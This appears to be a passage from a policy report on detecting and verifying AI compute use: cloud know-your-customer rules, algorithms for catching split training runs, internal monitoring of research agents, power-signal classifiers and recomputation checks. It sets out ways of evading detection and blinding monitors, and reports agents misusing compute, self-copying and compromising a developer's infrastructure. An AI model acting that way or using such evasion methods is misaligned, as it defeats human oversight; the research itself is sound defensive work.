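A know-your-customer check identifies the company renting compute and its ultimate owners. For the largest customers, Heim and colleagues suggest copying the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on the owners. Enhanced due diligence is expensive, but very few customers rent enough hardware to need it.

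In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of every foreign customer and report those who trained large models that could aid malicious cyber activity. Critics of such a broad requirement said it would do little against cyberattacks, raise privacy problems and make American providers less competitive. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted or finalised.

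The existing duties come from export control. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026) set conditions for licensing some chip exports to China, including that the recipient use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to prevent unauthorised remote use of the chips. Cloud rental had long been outside the export rules. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the rules, and reaffirmed this in 2014.

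The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), narrows that exception and requires data centres to perform "robust due diligence" on who owns their customers. Morrison Foerster explain that compute counts as "significant" above a total processing performance of 12 million. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. At 40 per cent of peak, these chips would take about ten years to perform 10^26 operations, but they could run eleven 64-accelerator experiments at a time. Data centres that already supply more than the threshold to companies from the listed countries have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

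The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as software that chooses which products to show online shoppers. A provider that relies on the exemption has to know what its customer's chips are doing, which it cannot learn from ownership records. So applying the exemption already requires classifying workloads, although the rule was written to control who gets the chips.

These checks would help little with American developers, since a provider could stop once it had confirmed that a customer and its parent company were American. Heim and colleagues recommend extending the checks to domestic developers of frontier models. Even then, the provider would learn only which company was responsible for an account, and jobs launched by an agent would appear to come from that company. The checks would mainly help connect accounts. If a developer rented from three providers through three subsidiaries,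 a regulator would have to establish that the subsidiaries had the same owner before it could add up the developer's compute.

### Two algorithms for finding split jobs

Compute structuring means splitting or altering workloads so that they fall outside a compute rule. The term comes from finance, where people break up a large transaction to stay below the amount that a bank must report. Seferis and Fist consider three forms. A developer could run a long training job as a series of shorter ones, each starting from the previous one's final weights. It could split the job among several accounts that run at the same time and exchange updates. Or it could disguise training as another workload, such as serving a model or simulating the weather.

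Seferis and Fist's method assumes that fewer than ten cloud providers can run frontier training, that those providers record the necessary measurements and know their customers, and that they share information about large jobs with each other or with a central body. It also assumes that developers are in a hurry. A typical training run takes about 100 days, and Seferis and Fist suppose that nobody would accept more than about 18 months. If splitting a run to avoid detection stretched it to three years or more, they would consider the rule effective, because the rest of the field would have moved on by then.

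The assumption about measurements is well supported, since providers need most of the data to run their business. The assumption about sharing is much less certain. Sharing is only partly in place, and Seferis and Fist acknowledge that it would require political agreement between the United States, the EU and China. The limit of ten providers may hold for the largest training runs, but far more companies can host small experiments.

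The first algorithm sorts individual jobs:

1. The provider identifies the customer and asks what the job is. If the customer declares it as training, the provider labels it "training" and stops.
2. Otherwise, the provider works out the job's maximum number of operations, its operations per second, and the bandwidth between its servers.
3. If all three figures reach their thresholds, the label is "training". If one or two do, it is "potentially training". If none does, it is "non-training".

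Seferis and Fist suggest 10^24 operations for the first threshold. This is a hundredth of the 10^26 in the 2023 executive order, so the pieces of a split run should still register. They would set the rate low enough that a frontier model would take three to four years to train. For a run of 10^26 operations over three years, the limit would be

10^26 / (3 × 365 × 86,400) ≈ 1.06 × 10^18 operations per second,

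which is the peak of about 1,060 accelerators. The bandwidth threshold would match the speed of the best connections between GPUs.

The labels apply to frontier training and can mislead about smaller jobs. Each agent in the Athanor campaign had a single server with eight GPUs. A fine-tuning job on one of these servers sends no traffic to other servers and falls far below the other two thresholds, so an undeclared job would be labelled "non-training" even though it changed a model's weights.

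The second algorithm takes all of one customer's jobs that might be training and looks for combinations:

1. It adds up jobs that ran one after another. If their total reaches the legal threshold, or their average rate reaches the rate limit, it marks the customer for inspection.
2. It adds up jobs that ran at the same time, but only if they exchanged more than a set amount of data, and applies the same two tests.
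3. It combines both kinds of job, again requiring the data exchange, and repeats the tests.

The algorithm repeats this for every period between the start of the customer's earliest job and the end of its latest. Jobs in a sequence do not have to exchange data, so the algorithm will sometimes add together unrelated jobs.

Splitting a training run into consecutive pieces helps the developer very little, because each piece has to run about as fast as the whole run would have, and the provider can detect the high rate in the first piece. A developer could stay under the limit by training slowly, but would then need at least three years to reach 10^26 operations. Adding other activity to disguise a job also helps very little, because the training still needs its operations and bandwidth, and the algorithm marks a job as suspicious if any one of the three figures is high.

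The method is weakest on jobs that run in parallel. In ordinary distributed training, the machines exchange an amount of data roughly equal to the model's size after every batch. Newer methods have cut this about 500-fold, though the experiments Seferis and Fist cite used models with at most a billion weights and four servers with eight H100s each. They argue that a frontier run would produce detectable traffic at regular intervals even after a 1,000-fold cut. They admit that the algorithm would fail if the machines exchanged almost no data during training. For example, a developer might train the specialised parts of a model separately and combine them at the end, and the algorithm would then treat the parts as unrelated jobs. When they wrote, nobody had shown that this works at the frontier. They advise governments to follow the research closely and say hardware-based proof may become necessary.

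Reinforcement learning regularly sends out new weights, sometimes to a different cluster, so a provider that flagged all of a training job's outside traffic would flag a good deal of normal work. This makes another part of the argument look dated already. Seferis and Fist say that a provider can treat such traffic as suspicious because a training job should not normally exchange data with the outside world.

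Seferis and Fist accept some false alarms because only a few companies can afford frontier training. But leading developers would exceed a limit of about 1,000 accelerators almost all the time. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI uses more than a thousand times that many, so flagging a company of that size for inspection would provide almost no information. The algorithms are better suited to finding an unknown developer trying to train a frontier model unnoticed.

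### Ten thousand small experiments

Seferis and Fist do not address automated research, but their rules are specific enough to test on it. The 64-accelerator experiment from the billing example performs at most 5.5 × 10^21 operations, about 1/180 of the 10^24 screening level. Its peak rate is 6.4 × 10^16 operations per second, about a sixteenth of the limit calculated above.

The label therefore depends on bandwidth. At eight accelerators per server, the experiment occupies eight servers, which a modern cluster connects with very fast links. If the provider measures bandwidth by the capacity of the links, the experiment is "potentially training". If it measures the traffic the job sends, an experiment with a small model could be "non-training" and would then never reach the second algorithm.

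If the provider counts capacity and the customer runs 10,000 of these experiments, their combined maximum is 5.5 × 10^25 operations, about half the 2023 US threshold and more than five times the EU's. Whether the algorithm adds the experiments together depends on how the customer schedules them.

| Schedule | What the algorithm adds together | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | All of them | Finishing takes 27 years; the total passes 10^25 after about five |
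| 100 at a time for 100 days, with little data exchange | At most 100 that ran one after another | 5.5 × 10^23 operations at a low rate, so no flag |
| 100 at a time for 100 days, with heavy data exchange | All of them | Six times the rate limit, so a flag |

The middle row is the most realistic, because an experiment on a training recipe doesn't need to exchange data with the other 99 running. Its result is a score and perhaps a crash report.

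Seferis and Fist would set the data threshold by multiplying the size of a frontier model by the expected number of weight updates, then reducing the result by a few orders of magnitude. With invented but plausible numbers, a model of one terabyte and 100,000 updates gives 100 petabytes, and a 1,000-fold reduction leaves 100 terabytes. If 10,000 experiments each produced ten kilobytes of results, they would exchange 100 megabytes, a million times less than the threshold. Even if each passed on a finished model with four billion weights, at two bytes per weight, the total would be 80 terabytes, still below the threshold.

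Automated research therefore resembles split training, the failure case that Seferis and Fist admit, even when nobody is trying to evade detection. The jobs are small and hardly communicate, yet together they can produce an important advance. Their findings can combine in an agent's notes, whereas the parts of a split training run eventually combine into one set of weights. The algorithms might still detect a later stage if the developer used the findings in a training run large enough to exceed the thresholds.

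A provider could detect the 10,000 experiments by keeping a running total of each customer's compute use, regardless of data exchange, as in Heim and colleagues' compute accounting. The customer would be using 6,400 accelerators for 100 days, which would be obvious from the bill. But a chatbot service could produce the same total, and counting short jobs would also flag ordinary hyperparameter searches.

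The measurements would be the same whether people or AI designed the experiments, so a provider could not tell from a flag which had done so. The provider could ask in the customer's declaration who proposed each experiment, but it could not check the answer without the developer's research records.

A provider's power to stop the work is limited for the same reason. Heim and colleagues consider cutting off an account highly feasible, since providers already do it to customers who break their terms. Providers can't currently stop a customer from using a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. A government that wanted to halt only AI-designed experiments would need the developer to identify them.

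### When the developer runs the data centre

Much of the most advanced AI work takes place at companies that own their data centres or have close financial ties to the owner. Google builds data centres for its own models. Heim and colleagues cite OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft, and Anthropic's with Amazon, as examples of close financial ties. They count companies that supply only themselves as compute providers, because a developer could otherwise avoid the rules by calling its compute use internal.

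When a developer owns its cluster, the records can be better, but they are no longer independent. The company can read the code, connect each job to a research project and ask the engineer about it. However, it has little reason to run a know-your-customer check on itself, and there may be no invoice from another company. An independent cloud provider could contradict a developer that rented 5,000 accelerators and claimed to have used 1,000, but a developer that owns the machines produces both the claim and the records that support it.

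Close partners may not be much more independent. Heim and colleagues warn that the provider and the developer have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting, since both profit from rapid progress. They recommend more outside scrutiny and a whistleblower scheme. In the longer term, they suggest licences for providers, rules that keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers, and possibly antitrust limits on the partnerships. Separating the companies would be slow and meet fierce opposition. Unannounced inspections look more practical, particularly if inspectors can compare the developer's records with evidence it does not control, such as chip deliveries and electricity bills.

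A company with 100,000 accelerators has 2.4 million chip-hours available each day. If its job scheduler accounts for 2.2 million, the inspectors can ask about the other 200,000. Repairs and idle time might explain the whole gap, but 200,000 chip-hours would also be enough for 130 of the 64-accelerator experiments, so the inspectors would need separate evidence of which machines had been idle. Even if the totals matched, the developer could still have mislabelled the jobs.

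A different problem arises when a provider rents compute to a rival. Google, for example, develops Gemini and also supplies cloud computing to Anthropic. If the law required Google to examine its customers' training jobs closely, Google could learn things that Anthropic wants to keep secret. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers report to the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, instead of passing on all their measurements. This would reduce the risk, but the provider would still have to examine the jobs. An independent inspector would be better for customers that compete with their provider.

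A developer may also use its own data centre and rented ones at the same time. It could run research agents in its own data centre, send their experiments to a cloud provider and collect the scores. The second algorithm could add the rented jobs to the developer's own only if the developer reported its own jobs in the same form. Otherwise, the algorithm would have only the cloud provider's records, which cover just the rented jobs.

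### Monitoring agents from inside the company

The developer has its own reasons to watch how agents use compute. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers build robust tools to detect internal agents "egregiously misusing compute", for instance by starting unauthorised training runs or using large amounts of inference to look for ways around safety controls. It came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants, and its contributors include researchers from American and Chinese institutions.

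These tools should be ready by the time agents automate most internal research and engineering. The paper's test for that point is whether a company would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. In one of the scenarios behind the recommendation, an agent receives compute for machine-learning experiments and uses it to study how to defeat its monitors or copy itself to other machines. In another, it compromises the servers so that staff no longer know what code is running. OpenAI discovered in July 2026 that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, so this second scenario is hard to dismiss as speculation.

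Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers use monitoring systems, internal security measures and limits on the compute available to each experiment. Unless there is strong evidence that a model is trustworthy, these tools should work even if it is trying to defeat them. If the developer found suspicious activity, it would restrict the agents' access and, if necessary, shut them down.

Compute limits are the simplest of these measures. If an agent may use only 1,600 chip-hours a day, it can run one experiment on 64 accelerators for 24 hours, which takes 1,536 chip-hours. An unauthorised run could still fit within the allowance, but a large one would need many agents or many days. The limit works even if no one recognises what the job is.

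All of this would help a company control its agents, which is a different aim from helping outsiders monitor the company. If managers had authorised agents to design and train a successor, a tool that looked for unauthorised jobs would correctly not flag the run. The paper comes closer to the outsiders' concern when it separately recommends that developers understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained and tested, even after agents have taken over the work.

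A job log would be useful for both purposes if it recorded which agent submitted each job and which model the agent was running. The Singapore Consensus, a July 2026 report by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), includes traceable identity and auditability among its ten principles for managing the risks of agents. It also calls for research on infrastructure to identify and authenticate agents so that others can trace their actions. In an AI company, the log might contain entries like these invented ones:

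| Job | Model that the agent ran | Person who approved it | Compute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | An engineer | 64 accelerators, 24 hours | Model B |
| 2 | B | An engineer | 64 accelerators, 24 hours | Model C |
| 3 | C | Nobody | 64 accelerators, 24 hours | Model D |

A cloud provider would have three identical bills, but a reviewer with the log could see that each new model had submitted the training job for the next one, and that nobody had approved the third job. Software could search millions of log entries for such chains by checking whether the model produced by one job had submitted a later one. The company could then require a person's approval before any chain grew beyond a set length.

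Calling the chain recursive self-improvement would still require capability tests. Each log entry should also link to the original proposal and its author, because an agent may only have submitted a job that an engineer designed. Agents often start other agents, so the log also has to record which agent started which. If it recorded only the last agent in a series of ten, the company would have trouble finding out who gave the original instruction.

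The log also needs protection from the agents it describes. The company could store it on separate machines that allow new entries but no changes to old ones, and issue each agent's credentials from a system that the agent cannot edit. Comparing the log with the hardware's own usage counters would help find jobs that were never logged, but not cases where an agent received permission for one experiment and ran another of the same size. To catch those, the company would have to examine the code that ran or the resulting model.

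## Experiments that identify workloads from power and hardware signals

A company can falsify its logs and bills more easily than its electricity use, which an inspector can measure with equipment the company does not control. In 2026, several researchers tested whether such measurements could identify what a chip was doing. They could usually tell training from inference on a single chip or server. None of the experiments tried to detect automated research, which involves both training and inference.

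### Why training and inference draw power differently

A language model answers a prompt in two stages. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy. In decode, it generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each new token, the chip must fetch the model's weights from memory but does relatively little arithmetic with them, so memory speed limits how fast it can generate tokens.

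A training step starts like prefill, with a forward pass through a batch of text. The chip then runs a backward pass to calculate how each weight should change, and an optimiser update applies the changes. For a model with 4 billion weights, the forward pass takes about 8 billion operations per token and the backward pass about 16 billion, so training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as reading it.

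The ratio of training to inference compute per token is of limited use to an inspector, because a chip doing inference can process three times as many tokens and stay just as busy. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100, most of them ordinary inference. In 101 of the 286, the balance of arithmetic to memory traffic fell within the range for training. The energy needed for each operation also varies with the number format and the data. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power readings alone put only a weak limit on how much hidden computation a chip could have done.

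The sequence of a workload's phases is more distinctive than its total power use. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) found that the optimiser update is the clearest sign of training. Gargiulo and Kulp expect memory speed to limit the update, which would explain why the chip's current briefly becomes quieter before the next forward pass. Nearly all of the useful signal is below 20 kHz, so measuring it does not require unusual equipment.

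Training on many chips adds a slower cycle to the power signal. About once a second, the chips compute at high power, then pause to exchange their proposed weight changes. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, model the pause as a power drop of roughly 30 per cent, based on published measurements. In a large cluster, the swings are big enough that grid operators treat them as an engineering problem. Servers that answer customers don't have this regular cycle, because they constantly add new requests to the batch and remove finished ones.

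### Teaching a classifier the difference

Supercomputer operators wanted to identify jobs long before anyone proposed an AI agreement, mainly to schedule them better. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) cites some of this work, including *Catch Me If You Can* (Copos and Peisert, 2020), which used power measurements to recognise supercomputer jobs. The earlier studies assumed that nobody was trying to hide what they were running.

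*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents a public dataset of 3,430 labelled jobs from a university cluster of Nvidia V100 chips. For each GPU, seven sensors recorded quantities such as power, temperature and memory use. The challenge was to identify which of 26 types of neural network a job was training, using about a minute of data. The best baseline method was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on the answer. It was right 93 per cent of the time on data from the middle of a job, but only about 82 per cent on the first minute, perhaps because most jobs begin by loading data similarly. Every job in the dataset was a training job, so the results don't show whether a classifier could distinguish training from inference.

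Rahman and Tajdari tested whether hardware readings can identify AI training, using 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. Once a second, they read nine counters built into the chip, including power draw, temperature, memory use and clock speed. Software cut the readings into windows of up to a minute and calculated 166 features for each, such as the average power and how regularly it rose and fell. A random forest learned from labelled examples which combinations of features indicated training.

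The classifier was 98.2 per cent accurate overall, even though the experimenters had deliberately disguised 421 of the training runs. It labelled every undisguised run correctly when its training data included the same types of GPU. Its accuracy on undisguised runs averaged 97.6 per cent when the type of workload was missing from that data. It also transferred well to a new type of GPU, provided that its training data covered the other eight. No run used more than eight GPUs.

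The weakness of this method is that software controlled by the operator reports the readings from the chip's internal counters, so a dishonest operator could replace them with readings from a permitted job. Rahman and Tajdari say their method needs tamper-resistant hardware to prevent this.

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 ordinary traces of five seconds each, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads such as sorting and matrix multiplication. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models it had not been trained on. Always guessing the most common category would have been right about 55 per cent of the time. However, all the inference they recorded was prefill, the processing of a prompt before a model writes any text. This may have made the test harder, because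 prefill resembles the first part of a training step, but the test left out text generation, on which chatbots and research agents spend much of their time.

Violations are likely to be rare, so many of either classifier's flags could be false. Rahman and Tajdari's version caught 98.9 per cent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of non-training work. If an inspector applied it to 10,000 jobs declared as inference, of which 100 were secretly training, it would flag about 99 of the 100 and about 303 of the 9,900 honest jobs. Only about a quarter of the flags would be correct.

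### A monitor that learns only permitted work

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) tested a different approach, in which the operator declares what a GPU will run, an inspector records the electrical signature of that work, and software raises an alarm whenever the current stops resembling it. Scher and Thiergart had already described this idea, but Kimpson found no earlier experiment that had tried it with sensors outside the chip. Its advantage is that the software needs no examples of prohibited work.

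Kimpson clamped a coil to the supply cable of one H200 GPU. The coil detected changes in the current by sensing the cable's magnetic field, and it recorded 23.4 hours over 62 runs at about 200,000 samples per second. All the AI work used one small language model with 168 million weights. Training, some of it disguised, counted as prohibited, while decode, prefill and idling were permitted.

Software divided the recordings into five-second windows and calculated 25 features of each, none of which depended on the overall size of the current. An isolation forest was then trained on permitted work. This method repeatedly splits the data at random and counts the splits needed to isolate each window. Unusual windows need fewer splits, so they get a higher score. Kimpson set the alarm threshold at the score that 5 per cent of windows exceeded in separate recordings of permitted work.

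The software flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the windows that contained prohibited training. On a separate test day, it wrongly flagged 0.6 per cent of decode windows and 0.1 per cent of idle ones. The prohibited windows came mostly from data that Kimpson had used while developing the method, so the test-day results are the stronger evidence.

For continuous monitoring, Kimpson required three of five consecutive windows to be flagged before an alarm began. The test day included 192 episodes, each lasting 5 seconds to 4 minutes, in which training alternated with declared inference on the same GPU. Four were excluded because they ran into the end of a recording, and the monitor detected the other 188. In 47 of these, an alarm was already on when the episode started. The median delay for episodes that set off a new alarm was 3.0 seconds. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared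 work.

These are very good results for a first test, though on a narrow problem. A real service runs many models with constantly changing demand, and the reference recordings would have to include each kind of work. Kimpson did not test how well the method works as more kinds of work are added, or whether one coil could monitor several GPUs.

### When the reference recordings are wrong

The monitor depends on its reference recordings, which an inspector could get wrong by accident. In one test, Kimpson left out prefill and idling, as if the operator had declared three kinds of work and the inspector had recorded only one. The alarm was then on for 99.97 per cent of the time that the GPU was idle. Kimpson calls this a loud failure because the inspector would notice it at once.

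Other mistakes produced no warning. The method uses one set of recordings to learn what permitted work looks like and another to set the threshold. When idling appeared in the second set but not the first, the threshold rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes while raising no alarms on permitted work. Even fairly small amounts of training during the reference recordings had a similar effect. A dishonest operator would have a reason to arrange this, and the recordings are made on its own hardware.

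Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recordings under conditions in which the operator cannot train, and that they periodically run known training jobs to check that the monitor still works. The working monitor flagged every window of such a job, while the one with the faulty threshold flagged 0.17 per cent of windows. The test job has to resemble training that an operator might hide, because a partly blinded monitor could still catch an obvious example. Recordings should also cover several days, because a reference based on a few minutes of one day's decode wrongly flagged 29 per cent of decode from other days.

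Classifiers trained on labelled examples have a similar weakness. Kimpson tested two classifiers built from Gargiulo and Kulp's data on the new recordings. One had learned from examples of both ordinary and disguised training, and it labelled every window of permitted prefill as training. The other had learned without the disguised examples. It mislabelled only 2.4 per cent of the prefill windows, but it completely missed one run of hidden training. An inspector could not have predicted these errors from either classifier's original results.

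### 27,000 false alarms a day

One false alarm in 8.8 hours would be tolerable for a single GPU. If the same rate held for 10,000 separately monitored units, the number of false alarms each day would be

10,000 × 24 / 8.8 ≈ 27,000.

If each took ten minutes to check, keeping up would take about 570 inspectors working eight-hour days. OpenAI alone uses the equivalent of more than a million H100s, so 10,000 units is a modest number.

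The true false-alarm rate could be much lower or higher, and the study is too short to predict how the method would perform on a busy cluster. The one false alarm occurred while the GPU was idle, which accounted for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours. Kimpson monitored only about 28 minutes of declared inference, and having no alarms in that time is statistically consistent with a rate as high as 6.3 an hour. At that rate, 10,000 busy GPUs would produce about 1.5 million false alarms a day.

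Kimpson would treat an alarm like an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, where inspectors investigate an unexpected reading before anyone concludes that a country has broken its commitments. The operator might have made a mistake or had a good reason to depart from its declaration. This approach is fair, but it doesn't reduce the number of investigations. Kimpson also varied the threshold and the number of flagged windows needed for an alarm. The monitor still found every episode, with at most two false alarms on decode and four on idle, so the results don't depend on one particular setting. But the paper doesn't show how to reduce the false alarm rate by a factor of thousands.

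If inspectors could handle ten false alarms a day from 10,000 GPUs, each GPU could produce an average of at most one every 1,000 days, or 24,000 hours. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a monitor met this standard, a tester would have to run it on permitted work for about three times as long, 72,000 GPU-hours, without a false alarm. That is 100 GPUs for 30 days, which a government or a large company could easily afford.

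Requiring simultaneous alarms from several GPUs would probably help more than a stricter threshold. A training job normally uses all eight GPUs in a server, so inspectors could ignore an alarm unless at least five of the eight GPUs triggered one within the same minute. At Kimpson's rate, independent false alarms would almost never meet that condition, even across 1,250 servers. But the false alarms might not be independent, because a software update could change the electrical signature of all eight GPUs at once and might reach every server in the building on the same night.

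Monitoring can also use fewer sensors. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham use one meter for the whole facility and look for the once-a-second rhythm of a large training run. Their software tracks the rhythm as it drifts, using a method borrowed from sonar. With a meter that took at least two readings a second, it detected 96 per cent or more of undisguised runs from five minutes of data. Combining the results over a day produced three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run. At that rate, 10,000 such meters would produce about 15 false alarms a day if inspectors restarted the test every morning. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) reports that the rhythm can also be detected from further away, on the grid side of the facility's meter.

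These facility readings all came from a simulated data centre with one dominant job and a few small training and fine-tuning jobs in the background. The background was the same whether the dominant job was training or inference, so the software learned to disregard it. This makes sense for finding a secret frontier model, but experiments like the Athanor campaign, which used four servers, would be part of the background. A facility meter therefore avoids many false alarms by leaving small experiments undetected.

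### Reinforcement learning is missing

The table lists what each physical experiment recorded. None of the four lists reinforcement learning among its workloads.

| Study | Chips | Recordings | What the software had to distinguish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | V100 cluster | 3,430 jobs | 26 types of network, all in training |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine Nvidia types, up to eight GPUs at once | 1,404 runs, about 117 GPU-hours | Training from everything else |
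| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200 | 930 ordinary five-second traces | Training, inference (prefill only) and non-AI work |
| Kimpson | One H200 | 62 runs, 23.4 hours | Declared work from everything else |

This is a serious omission, because reinforcement learning mixes inference with training. Suppose an iteration takes ten minutes, 75 per cent of it spent generating answers. A classifier that labelled each five-second window would produce 90 "inference" labels and 30 "training" labels. Even if every label were correct, an inspector who went by the majority would wrongly conclude that the job was inference.

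A monitor like Kimpson's might catch the weight update, because it needs only a few unusual windows in a row. But a monitor on machines that only generate answers would detect only decode and prefill. The inspector would have to link these machines to the training machines, perhaps through the new weights that pass between them. The organisers of the *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* include among their open questions the related problem of extending compute accounting to multi-stage pipelines, such as synthetic data generation and distillation.

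Evaluation can also be mistaken for training. When a developer tests a new model on thousands of questions at once, the servers run synchronised forward passes, and Kimpson, Baker and Graham warn that this can produce a rhythm like that of training. A research cluster runs such tests constantly, so it may cause more false alarms than a chatbot service.

### Why a perfect classifier would miss research agents

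Even if researchers solved all these problems, labeling workloads as training or inference would not detect self-improvement, because research agents would be classed as inference and routine tuning as training. The table shows how a perfect classifier would label some activities from earlier sections.

| Activity | Correct label | Could it be part of recursive self-improvement? |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot answers customers | Inference | No |
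| A research agent plans the next experiment | Inference | Yes |
| An agent rewrites its own instructions and tools | Inference | Yes |
| A conventional program searches for better settings | Training | No |
| An agent fine-tunes a possible successor | Training | Yes |

An agreement that limited a cluster to inference could therefore still allow it to host thousands of research agents. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a plan to test claims of this kind by equipping two servers, each with eight H100s, and letting an independent team attack the verification system. One of its example claims, that a cluster "ran only inference during the reporting period", could be true of a cluster full of research agents.

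Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that signals from a chip do not reveal what an inference job is about. An agent designing a training experiment and an agent fixing a shopping website could run the same model on the same software, with prompts of similar length. The current drawn by the chip would depend mainly on how many tokens the model was reading and writing. *flop around and find out llm training workload size*, a forum post, describes an attempt to estimate the number of operations in a training run from the power, memory and interconnect signals of two V100s. A reliable estimate would be valuable for enforcing a compute threshold, but it could not identify who had designed the run.

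Kimpson's approach seems to avoid the problem because it looks for any departure from declared work. It could suit a cluster that serves a few finished models all year, but AI research is much less predictable. A new model design, a different batch size or a faster kernel could each change the signature, so inspectors would have to keep recording new references. The monitor was in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time on undeclared non-AI work. This was correct under its rules, but it suggests the monitor might also be in alarm much of the time on a cluster where people try something new every day, and those alarms would show only that something had changed.

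### An experiment that would test the right distinction

None of these studies compared traces of research led by people with traces of research led by agents, though such an experiment would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could randomly assign 60 small projects, such as improving a model's score on a set of mathematics problems, to three equal groups. People would choose the experiments in the first group, AI agents in the second, and a conventional search program in the third. All the projects would run on the same cluster with the same software and compute budget, and some in each group would involve reinforcement learning.

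The researchers would record the current at each server, the chips' own counters, the network traffic and the start and end of every job. They would also need recordings from the servers that ran the agents' models. They would label the data using the projects' files, which would show who proposed each experiment and who approved it.

A classifier would learn from two thirds of the projects and then try to label the rest. Each project should stay entirely in one set, because the classifier could otherwise learn to recognise a particular project's model or data, which would make its score misleadingly high. Gargiulo and Kulp took the same precaution by testing on models that their classifier had not learned from. The effective sample size would be the number of projects, even though the recordings might contain millions of five-second windows. In a test on 20 projects, half led by people and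 half by agents, a classifier would have to label at least 15 correctly before guesswork became an unlikely explanation. With 60 projects, the third kept for testing would include only about 13 from those two groups, so the researchers would need around 90 projects.

Cost should not be a great obstacle. If each project cost $12,000, as the Athanor campaign did, 90 projects would cost about $1.1 million, plus the salaries of the people leading 30 of them. Smaller projects would cost much less.

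The most informative part would be a replay, in which a person would resubmit an agent's jobs with the same code, data and settings. The readings within each job should be the same, apart from noise, because the chip would do the same computation. If the classifier still labeled the two versions differently, it would have to be using information from outside the jobs, such as the interval between a result and the next experiment or the burst of inference in between. If it could no longer tell them apart once researchers also matched those intervals, it was probably relying on the timing.

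Timing is a plausible clue, but conventional search programs need a separate group because they can start experiments as quickly as agents do. Many clusters also queue jobs until chips are free, which could easily hide how long a person or an agent took to decide. The bursts of inference would be a better clue if inspectors could monitor both groups of servers. They would be less useful if the people leading projects also relied on coding agents, as most researchers at the leading companies now do. The experiment should therefore include projects with different degrees of human control, perhaps using Epoch AI's scale, instead of comparing agents only with people who work unaided.

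A second experiment could test whether monitoring can detect recursion. In half of the agent-led projects, each new model would become the research agent for the next round, while in the other half the original model would remain the agent throughout. If the old and new models had the same design and size, their power signatures would probably be nearly identical. An inspector would then have to rely on network records of weight transfers and on capability tests, using power readings only as supporting evidence.

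## Checking what a computer ran by recomputation and cryptographic proof

Power readings are hard to fake, but they reveal little about what a job was for. Alternatively, the operator can declare what it ran and a verifier can test the declaration, ideally without seeing model weights or source code. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) summarises a meeting in May at which over 100 researchers and engineers discussed ways of doing this. Some of these methods are working prototypes and others are only designs.

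Most of these methods start with a commitment, in which the operator gives the verifier a hash of its records before learning which ones the verifier will check. If the operator later altered a record, the hash would no longer match. The hash by itself reveals nothing useful about the contents.

### Rerunning a random sample

The most direct check is to run a job again and compare the results. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design for doing this between parties that don't trust each other:

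1. Devices on the network cables capture evidence of what passes between the operator's servers. The operator keeps the full records and commits to them.
2. The verifier later picks some of the records at random.
3. The operator loads those records into a set of isolated machines, which rerun the jobs.
4. The machines return an answer in a format that both sides agreed in advance, such as "match" or "no match".

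The verifier has to trust the isolated machines to compute correctly, and the operator has to trust them not to leak anything. The design reduces the trust needed by having several different kinds of machine repeat each calculation under physical monitoring.

Rerunning a job is useful only if the same inputs produce the same outputs, and on GPUs they often don't, because of rounding. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds to 1,000, and the same happens if it adds another 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010. GPUs add long lists of numbers in an order that can vary, and a tiny difference can change the next word a language model produces. A verifier could tolerate small mismatches, but an operator might then hide information in them. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026)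 found that these rounding decisions are predictable and that software imitating the GPU can reproduce them exactly, so a verifier could insist on identical outputs.

Checking a small sample is usually enough, as it is with comprehension audits and chip registries. If a share f of the declared jobs is false and the verifier checks n of them at random, the chance of catching at least one false job is 1 − (1 − f)^n. This is about 95 per cent when f is 1 per cent and n is 300.

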